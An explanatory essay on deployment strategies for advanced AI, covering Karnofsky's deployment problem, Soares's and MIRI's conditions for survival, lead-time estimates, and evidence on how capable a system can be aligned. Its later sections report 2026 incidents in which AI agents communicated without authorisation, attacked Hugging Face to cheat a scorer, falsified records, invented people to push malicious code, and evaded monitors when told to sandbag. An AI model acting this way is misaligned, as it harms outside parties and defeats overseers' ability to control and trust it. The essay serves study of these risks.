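# Finding a workable deployment strategy for advanced AI

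## What is a deployment strategy, and why is one safe AI system not enough?

A deployment strategy for advanced AI is a plan for what the first group able to build very powerful AI would do with it, or do instead of building it, so that nobody's AI causes a catastrophe. Deployment strategy is part of AI safety, but much of the field's technical work has the narrower aim of getting a particular AI system to do what its developers intend. A developer could achieve that while other companies and governments are still building dangerous systems. Deployment strategy covers what the developer should do about those other groups, both before and after its own system works.

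### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work, including science and engineering, at least as well as skilled humans. People often call this "human-level AI", but the term is loose because a system can far exceed every human at one task and fall short of an ordinary person at another. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

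Superintelligence may arrive soon after AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt AI development, argues in *The Problem* that AI probably won't stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. Part of its argument is a comparison with evolution. The human birth canal could widen only so far before it hindered walking, which limited the growth of the brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. AI may still face other limits, so we don't know how long the interval between AGI and superintelligence would be. Its length matters for planning because a strategy that needs several years of work by AGI fails if superintelligence arrives after several weeks.

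Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines misalignment as a system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviating from what the developers intended. This can happen even after apparently successful training, because good behaviour in training may not carry over to actual use. The most worrying form is scheming, in which a system pursues misaligned goals covertly while appearing to be aligned, for instance by deliberately performing badly in a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer who observes good behaviour may therefore be unable to tell whether the system is aligned or scheming. Misalignment need not be covert, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the term for a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents from OpenAI. *AI Alignment Is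 Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that one agent described the exploit as outside the intended scope and the agents went on with it.

Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be a disaster, but not a catastrophe in this sense. AI might cause a catastrophe because scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion all confer power. A system that outperformed the best humans at all of them, and whose goals conflicted with human control, might be able to take that control away. The same skills make AGI attractive to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that AGI will bring both "incredible benefits" and severe harms, and distinguishes harm through misalignment from harm through misuse,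 where a person directs the AI towards a harmful end.

### Two meanings of "deployment"

In the AI industry, deploying a model means putting it into use. Usually this means releasing it to customers, but companies also deploy models to their own staff, before or instead of releasing them.

In the term "deployment strategy", deployment means using powerful AI to change the world's situation, which is broader than releasing a product. A company could sell a model to half the world's businesses and still have no deployment strategy, if it had no idea how the sales would keep somebody else from causing a catastrophe. Another company might have a strategy without releasing anything, because it plans to use its AI only for research on making later systems safe. A plan to refrain from building AGI and press governments to stop everyone else also counts, even though it involves no deployment.

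### Karnofsky's minefield

In December 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Racing through a minefield* for a general audience (Karnofsky, 2022). He asks what someone about to develop extremely powerful AI should do, and calls this the deployment problem.

Karnofsky assumes that AI able to automate everything humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century. He also assumes that such systems may well end up with dangerous goals of their own, that preventing this could take significant extra effort, and that it could be hard to tell whether a given system is dangerous. When developers penalise bad behaviour in training, the system may stop behaving badly, or it may learn to avoid bad behaviour only where humans could still intervene. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because how people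 behave when they have no power over you is a poor guide to how they will behave once they have it. As a result, a company can make a product safe enough to sell with much less effort than it would need to make the system robustly safe.

If a careful company in this position moves fast, it may deploy a system that looks aligned but isn't, and so cause the catastrophe itself. Karnofsky calls this "action risk" in a longer treatment of the problem.

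If the company holds back instead, that doesn't stop anyone else, so a less careful developer may build advanced AI first and run the same risk with fewer precautions. This is called inaction risk, and it is why "just don't build it" is not yet an answer for a single company.

Even if a company builds an AI system that is both powerful and safe, other developers may still be building unsafe ones, and the company has to decide what to do about them. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to kill every runner, including those who step carefully.

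In theory, the company should deploy whenever the risk of deploying is smaller than the risk of not deploying. Karnofsky concedes that this rule is hard to apply. The company must estimate how safe its own system is and how dangerous and imminent everyone else's are, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that its own is the safe one. Two rivals could therefore both follow the rule in good faith and each decide to deploy first.

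Karnofsky hopes that, at any given time, careful developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain the careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage. He thinks this will take more than alignment work. Developers would also look for evidence of danger and show it to others, since people could slow down after a convincing demonstration when an argument would not have persuaded them. They would make deals or even merge to reduce the pressure to race. They would share safety methods widely but guard a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are nearly all a thief needs to run a copy. Governments would watch for dangerous projects worldwide and stop them. Once the careful developers had systems they could trust, they would deploy them with some urgency, both to help with these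 efforts and to make it harder for a dangerous system to gain money or allies. In his view, ordinary commercial incentives would produce little of this, so a lot depends on whether the people in charge understand the danger and will accept a lower chance of winning the race.

How much a deal between companies could achieve depends on why they are racing. The 2022 essay describes two companies that would both love to go slowly but hurry because each fears the other. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI company Anthropic, strongly rejected this as a general account of AI development. He did not think that every developer wished to slow down and felt forced to race. If he is right, removing the fear of rivals would not be enough to slow the race, because some developers would continue at the same speed. He also said that if humanity stayed reckless,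 things had roughly a 50% chance of going well, but that humanity was taking far more risk than it should.

### An aligned system and a rival four months behind

The alignment problem is the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as its developers intend. Solving it does not solve the deployment problem, which is strategic and political.

Suppose company A has built an aligned AGI. Company B has skipped most of the alignment work and will have an equally capable system in four months. A has solved the alignment problem for its own system, but that doesn't make B's system any safer. A's lead, the time before a rival can build an equally capable system, is four months, and A has to decide how to use it. It could give B its alignment methods, if B is willing to take the time to use them. It could take its evidence to a government, if a government can act that quickly.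 It could set its AGI to work on defences, if four months is enough to develop them. Or it could keep selling its product and hope, which is the only option that requires no plan.

Some invented numbers illustrate the same point. If ten developers each build a system with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If one developer makes its own system perfectly safe and does nothing further, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Real risks would not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, and nobody knows the true figures. But the arithmetic shows that, to make a large difference, the owner of the safe system would have to use it to reduce the risk from the other nine.

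The difficulty would remain even if alignment took little extra effort. Karnofsky considers a world in which building a safe system takes only about 10 percent more effort than building a dangerous one, and he still finds it nerve-wracking because so many developers might choose not to make that extra effort.

His longer treatment follows an imaginary company, Magma, which could build transformative AI within a year and probably has six months to two years before anyone else deploys something comparable. In the first phase, Magma mainly tries to build a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. The second phase begins when it has one, and the threat then comes from less careful developers elsewhere. This phase lasts until the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI is very low worldwide. These first two phases make up what the field calls the acute risk period, when some actor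 could cause a catastrophe by building or running unaligned AI. The period therefore continues after Magma has built an aligned system.

The two problems also affect each other. A leading developer might know how to align its system but need another three months to do so. If it believes that a rival is two months away, it may launch before that work is done. A failure of deployment strategy would then have produced a misaligned system that the developer knew how to avoid.

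A rival's system can cause trouble even if it is aligned. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, supposes that developers do solve alignment, in the sense that each AGI follows the orders of the people who control it. If nobody prevents others from building AGI, more and more people will be able to order one to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by turning on the others although all would do better by cooperating. In his version the number of players keeps growing and there is only one round, because the first to attack probably wins. Readers disputed that the first attacker has such an advantage. One replied that biotechnology is the closest thing to a field that favours the attacker so heavily, and doubted that the rest of the world works that way. Herd himself thought that a handful of governments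 with such systems might coexist for a while, much as nine nuclear powers have so far. The danger from aligned rivals depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. If Herd is right about the attacker's advantage, a safe developer has to worry about every rival, including those whose systems are aligned.

Großmann gives a different reason why safe systems might not make the world safe. He thinks that the main problem is how AI systems, people and institutions interact, and that alignment does not carry over from single systems to groups of them. His evidence includes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann grants that no study of this kind shows that the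 individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so their existing flaws could explain part of the result. The harms in these experiments are also far less severe than extinction. He answers that small changes in a complex society can cross thresholds in ways that nobody foresees, and that one cannot identify the catastrophic risks in advance. This is a good reason to keep monitoring AI systems after their release, but it does not give company A more than its four months.

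Großmann also objects to talk of "solving" alignment once and for all. Karnofsky dislikes the phrase too, because he expects a series of alignment problems for systems of different capability, some of which may be easy. Anyone proposing a deployment strategy therefore has to specify which system it relies on and how capable that system must be.

### Two questions and four kinds of answer

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, lists what would have to go right for humanity to survive the arrival of AGI. Two of his conditions concern deployment strategy. The first is that some strategy exists that would prevent catastrophe without needing more capability than early systems can have while staying aligned. The second is that at least one leading organisation knows such a strategy and accepts it.

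The main candidate strategies fall into four kinds, which a developer could combine. In the first, a developer uses an early AGI for a single decisive task, often called a pivotal act, after which nobody can cause a catastrophe with unaligned AI. In the second, early aligned systems work out how to align their more capable successors, so that safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities. In the third, widely used safe AI systems protect the world from unsafe ones, for example by finding and repairing security flaws before a hostile system can exploit them. In the fourth, governments halt or slow the development of dangerous AI everywhere until developers know how to build it safely.

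## What conditions must a workable strategy meet?

Soares's two conditions on deployment strategy belong to a longer list, which he divides into three groups. He calls the list a toy model and says it is incomplete. It covers only misalignment, and he leaves out misuse because he expects that a world able to meet all the other conditions would probably cope with misuse too.

### Soares's list

The first group concerns the state of the world. Besides the two conditions on strategy, it requires that a leading organisation have enough time to build AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that all those able to build it are cautious and avoid putting much pressure on each other. Governments also must not blunder in ways that stop a capable group from acting. For instance, a competition authority might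 break up an alliance of careful developers and cause its members to start racing again.

The second group of conditions is technical. People who work on alignment must have a central influence on how developers build AGI, and they must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. It also matters whether many people can do the work at once, because if each step has to wait for the one before, extra researchers don't help much and the project needs years. Much of this work has to happen before an AGI exists to study, unless the world can refrain from deploying misaligned systems while the research continues.

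The third group of conditions concerns the organisation's conduct. The team that first has AGI must take alignment seriously, and its management must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one while experts disagree and everybody is in a hurry. People who notice warning signs need enough standing inside the organisation to act on them. The team also has to stay together and keep its methods secret, because it loses part of its lead if members leave to found a rival or if ideas leak. Soares thinks the size of the lead could determine whether the team has three years to work on alignment or six months.

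Not every condition is strictly necessary. Soares allows that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between developers. He also mentions avoiding the alignment problem altogether by copying human brains in software before anyone builds AGI, but he isn't hopeful about it.

### How likely is it that everything goes right?

Soares thinks survival would require an improbable series of events, and in 2022 he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. He wrote the list for people who thought his prediction of catastrophe depended on an improbable series of accidents.

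To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose survival depends on five conditions, each with a 60 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. But a society that handles one condition well is probably better than average at the others. Suppose instead that half of possible worlds are competent and have a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition, while the other half have a 30 percent chance. Each condition still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ÷ 2, or about 30 percent.

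Soares himself accepts that the conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He adds that no number of further conditions could push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That is true only if a competent humanity would almost certainly meet all the conditions. In the invented example, half of the worlds are competent, but even these have a 10 percent risk of failing each condition, so a list of twenty conditions would bring the chance of survival down to about 6 percent.

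For Soares the correlation is mostly bad news, because he thinks we live in one of the less competent worlds. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID-19. He says it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He therefore doubts that an AI accident short of catastrophe would make governments act sensibly. But one government's failures in one crisis are weak evidence about how several governments and companies would handle a different one. He also grants that his argument would fail if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. The correlation also lets us revise our estimates as we see which conditions humanity meets. In the invented example, if humanity meets the first condition, the chance that it meets the second rises from 60 to 75 percent.

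A commenter who writes as titotal objected that Soares's list relies on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. An AI system might do things its developers didn't want without coming close to causing human extinction.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected our ancestors for skill at science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. In the board game Go, about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a human professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. The program AlphaGo Zero then needed about three days of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned in 2,500 years.

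Bensinger granted that Go proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical data, though he thought it a strong hint. His examples make it plausible that AI can become far better than people at research, but they are weaker evidence that the first AGI would be. He used "early" loosely, to mean any AGI built within five years of the first attempt at a system that could replace human engineers in a hard science. His examples also don't establish whether skill at research would be enough to win a conflict with people who own the computers and have other AI systems to help them. If titotal is right, developers could make some mistakes with early AGI and learn from them. The condition that researchers must foresee every lethal problem would then apply only to later, more capable systems.

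### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

Soares's list doesn't put its conditions in any order in time. MIRI (2017), in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, had earlier arranged similar conditions in a chain. It started from a good outcome and repeatedly asked what would most likely have led to it:

1. In the long run, humanity works out what a good future would be and brings it about.
2. To do that it needs a stable period, in which people can gain knowledge and judgement without having to hurry.
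3. Before the stable period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period. MIRI expects irreversible decisions about the far future to go badly if people make them under severe time pressure.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of specific tasks in science and engineering.
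6. That calls for a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. To build one, a well-run project needs a technical lead, and its developers need to understand how each part of their system contributes to solving a problem.
8. Developers will have this understanding only if researchers deliberately steer towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

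The last step affects how much time a developer needs. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after they were built without a delay of several years, so the choice of AGI design could matter more than how hard the developer works at the end.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger corrected two misreadings of the chain. It was a guess about what would have happened if things turned out well, but some readers took it for MIRI's plan to build AGI. MIRI advised developers to make alignment the top priority and to limit the system's capabilities, but others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought it was advising as little alignment work as possible. The reason for limiting capabilities was that each additional one has to be aligned and can fail. A reader then asked about developers who find a flaw they can't fix and keep the system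 too small for the flaw to show. Bensinger answered that developers who had to rely heavily on this would probably be in a really bad position. He wanted a system that wouldn't look for harmful solutions and would fail safely if it turned out much more intelligent than its developers intended.

Aligning an AI to do a limited task may not be easier than aligning it to do a grand one. A reader argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, while doing one small task "without undesirable side effects" may not, because "undesirable" covers so much. Yudkowsky replied that humans have no such tidy set of goals to extract. He said developers would have to infer what people want in situations far beyond those covered in training, and would have to rely on human judges whom a dangerous system could fool.

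MIRI also thought other, less likely routes to a good outcome were worth some effort. Only steps 5 to 7 assume that an AGI ends the danger. If governments stopped dangerous development by treaty, they would reach the stable period without those steps.

### What counts as an adequate project?

MIRI's seventh step required an "operationally adequate" project that met seven criteria: strong security, secrecy about research, trustworthy command, commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy priority on alignment. Yudkowsky had described much the same criteria in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI released in 2022. He combined the security mindset and the priority on alignment into one dimension. He described several levels for each dimension, from "token" upwards, and considered anything below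 "adequate" insufficient.

| Dimension | Token level | Adequate level |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who holds real power opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the system |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery unpublished, at some cost to themselves | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
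| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort, and the AGI runs on guarded machines with no outside connection |
| Common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship | Leaders aim in the long run at what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and in the short run put avoiding harm before their own good ideas |
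| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI won't automatically do what they want | Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and a technical leader who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky considered secrecy necessary because he expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align for even one minimal task. Anyone with the code could turn that AGI into a world-destroying system by removing its safeguards and running it at full power, and he thought somebody would do so if the code leaked during that year. Even a leak of the main ideas would be disastrous, because he guessed that a rival could use them to build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

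He demanded commitment to the common good for another reason. He expected the first aligned AGI to be too weak to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone else from building one. That would give them a veto over every later use of AGI, including uses that humanity's long-term future might depend on. A project with excellent security but bad leaders could therefore end the acute risk period and still do permanent harm.

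Merging two careful projects doesn't always produce a better one. If one project screens its staff thoroughly and the other only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged project will include unscreened staff. One commenter added that secrecy is limited anyway, since researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor.

In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its criteria. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind, now part of Google, was the obvious candidate for having adequate resources, but he rated neither it nor OpenAI as close to adequate in alignment mindset. He considered this the hardest criterion because people who lack the mindset can't easily recognise it in others, and he wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares to judge it correctly. That criterion is of little use to outsiders, who can more easily check whether a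 board would let its technical staff abort the project, or how far ahead of its rivals a developer is.

### A test for any strategy

The "adequate" column depends on Yudkowsky's expectations about AGI, and someone who thinks alignment is easier will find parts of it excessive. But four requirements apply to almost any strategy regardless of those expectations, and all the candidates in the later sections can be judged against them.

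The first condition is that a strategy must not require AI more capable than developers can keep aligned at the time. The strategy should also leave some margin, because a system may turn out more capable than its developers intended. A strategy that uses no powerful AI, such as a treaty, easily meets this condition, but a treaty that can work only if AGI monitors compliance still has to meet it.

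The second is time:

*time to align the system + time to carry out the strategy ≤ lead + time gained by agreement*

Time is counted from when the leader has a system capable enough for its strategy, so alignment work finished before then doesn't use up any of the lead. The leader must be ahead of every rival that might cause a catastrophe, including the careless ones, so an agreement with the nearest rival gains only the time until the next one catches up. A theft can reduce the lead to almost nothing overnight, so the calculation must also account for security. If titotal is right that early rogue systems would lose, the deadline is later, when somebody can build a system that would win. For a strategy that builds no AGI, the alignment term is zero for now, and the treaty or law must take effect before anyone builds a dangerous system.

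Third, someone must have the authority and resources to act. A company may know how to make the world's computer systems safer but be unable to make anyone install the fixes, while a government that could require them may lack the expertise to develop them.

Fourth, the strategy needs a rule for stopping that specifies what evidence would halt the project, who decides, and what happens afterwards. Bensinger explained "trustworthy command" partly as a requirement that managers without technical expertise not interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. Without a rule agreed in advance, the decision falls to people who have spent years on the project and believe that a rival is close behind. The developer also needs some idea of who will be in the lead if it stops.

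### How much time do current leads allow?

Nobody can measure a lead in AGI before AGI exists, but the gaps between today's leading developers are small. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are for models rather than companies, so a company that replaced its own best model would keep the lead for longer than seven weeks. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164.

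Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind closed models on each day from January to late May 2026. The average gap was four months if an open model counted as caught up once the difference was no longer statistically significant, and six months if its score had to be strictly higher. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

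The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one nearly seven months older. AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry and Lee, 2026) found a similar gap, with GLM-5.3 performing at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a broader index and found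 on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

The true gaps may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Closed developers also have not released some of their best models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that Chinese developers, who make many open-weight models, might fall nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models.

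Suppose a developer has just built the system its strategy needs. It will take four months to align it and two more to carry out the strategy. Both numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky would think them far too low. If the developer has a seven-week lead and no agreement with anyone, it is more than four months short of the six it needs.

If the developer persuades every other leading closed developer to wait, the open-weight developers become the nearest threat. Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap leaves the developer three months short of the six it needs, and Epoch's average of four months leaves it two months short. The gap of six to seven months in hacking would be just enough, and so would Epoch's four months if public tests understate the gap by almost half. Even this optimistic plan therefore works only if all the closed competitors cooperate and the larger estimates of the gap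 are right.

If alignment takes a year, Yudkowsky's minimum, and acting still takes two months, the developer needs fourteen months. None of the current gaps is that long, and neither was GPT-4's lead. Even with a nine-month gap, the developer would need five more months, which it could gain only through an agreement that also bound the makers of open-weight models, or through governments able to impose one. Otherwise it would have to do much more of the alignment work before that period began, or choose a strategy that works with a less capable system.

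## How capable a system can developers align today?

Alignable capability is the highest level of capability at which developers can keep a system aligned at a given time. A strategy that works with a less capable system helps a developer only if the developer knows this limit. There is no agreed way to measure it.

### Why there is no agreed measure

A system's capability depends on the task and on how much computing power it may use. AISI found in 2026 that AI agents look more capable when testers raise the usual limits on computing. Capability also depends on whether agents can work together. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws but, in tests, could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. That month, hundreds of agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model of similar size, jointly broke into a real company.

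Alignment is harder to measure than capability because a scheming system may pass the same tests as an aligned one, especially if it can tell it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out AISI's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested as one limitation of its own alignment results.

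A failed test also shows only that one developer didn't align one system in one training run. The same developer might have succeeded with another six months of work. So passes and failures don't establish lower and upper bounds on how capable a system developers can align.

People also disagree about how well a system must behave to count as aligned. Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed a decisive feat of engineering if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 percent. That is a lenient standard for an enormously powerful system. A coding assistant needs far less power but must meet a stricter standard, because nobody would buy one that deleted the company's files on 1 percent of jobs.

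The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from behaviour in tests, behaviour in real use, and developers' own risk assessments. The distinction between tests and real use became less clear in 2026, when agents that were supposed to be solving test problems attacked real companies and people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of problems, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. Some of the problems could not be solved in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed after spending six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

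About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

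The agents were trying to cheat. Many already had the answers to their problems, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators have some idea why the agents went ahead. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent joined anyway. One justified joining by writing that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher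 for access to data, saying this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied.

Calling this an attempted takeover would be an exaggeration. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, and the ones the investigators found were small experiments aimed at the scorer. But the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

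OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to probe, and the training process then rewarded this. Unauthorised communication also rose, which OpenAI believes came from training agents to collaborate on shared tasks. The test made the behaviour worse because it included problems that were too hard for the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

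An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own alarm didn't lead it to the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

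### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI also had an incident in the same month. To compare two simulated computer networks, it had agents attack them in 122 runs using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

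In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

Both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 percent) for Sol. These percentages are less reliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used.

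AISI had also made mistakes in the instructions for some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since Mythos 5 did similar things in some runs where it had all it needed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI hadn't specifically forbidden them to deceive people, having assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it took them for part of the exercise. If it did, the runs are weaker evidence of bad intentions, but just as worrying for anyone who relies on an agent to know where its task ends.

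There is less evidence from ordinary use, where AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour. In tests, models commonly broke the rules in milder ways. A week before the incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill.

### Is GPT-6 Astra better aligned?

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, after stepping up training against the kinds of behaviour seen in July. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also used lessons from the Hugging Face attack to build a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in none.

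On 28 September AISI published a less favourable comparison. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on.

Both results can be right. OpenAI's test resembled an incident the company had just studied in detail, so Astra may have learned to behave well in that sort of situation without becoming more respectful of limits in general. If so, the 0 percent reflects a fix for a known fault that didn't extend to the one AISI found. But OpenAI also says Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. A more skilled model may see more ways to attack without being more willing to use them, so AISI's result is weaker evidence about Astra's willingness to attack than about the danger it poses.

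All the favourable results are harder to interpret because OpenAI reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it mostly saw evasion when it had asked for it. Even so, Astra appears to misbehave less than Sol, but its misbehaviour also appears harder for OpenAI to detect.

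OpenAI's rating is a self-assessment, which is a weakness because OpenAI chooses the tests and wants to release the model. OpenAI did publish the unwelcome result about monitoring along with the good ones, which is some reason to take the assessment seriously, but not to rely on it for systems much more capable than Astra.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Most of these results come from models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI ran the July tests without the standing instructions, filters and automatic reviews used in its public products, and without the systems that normally monitor its models' reasoning. In its July runs, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that the developers use to block dangerous hacking. OpenAI's figures of 48 and 0 percent are also for models without production safeguards.

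This makes the results a poor guide to what customers will encounter. OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the software and instructions of its public product. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. These are all the company's own estimates, made afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

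For assessing alignable capability, though, the missing safeguards are an advantage. A test without filters gives a clearer view of the model itself, because a filter that stops an attack doesn't change what the model was trying to do. Restored instructions are more complicated because they may improve a model's behaviour without blocking anything. That would mean the model follows limits only when someone states them. An organisation could accept this if it could foresee every limit it needed to state, but AISI didn't foresee that it had to forbid fake identities.

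Developers need to estimate two levels of capability: the level at which they can make a model reliable by itself, and a higher level at which they can still use it safely with filters and monitors around it. Which level matters depends on the strategy. Monitoring may be enough if AI does ordinary research and people can stop it and repair any damage, but it isn't enough if the AI must take large actions faster than people can follow. Monitoring will also become less useful if later models are even better than Astra at evading it.

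### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes on its website, Yudkowsky argues that fixing every fault developers find in today's systems would give little assurance about a system powerful enough to kill everyone.

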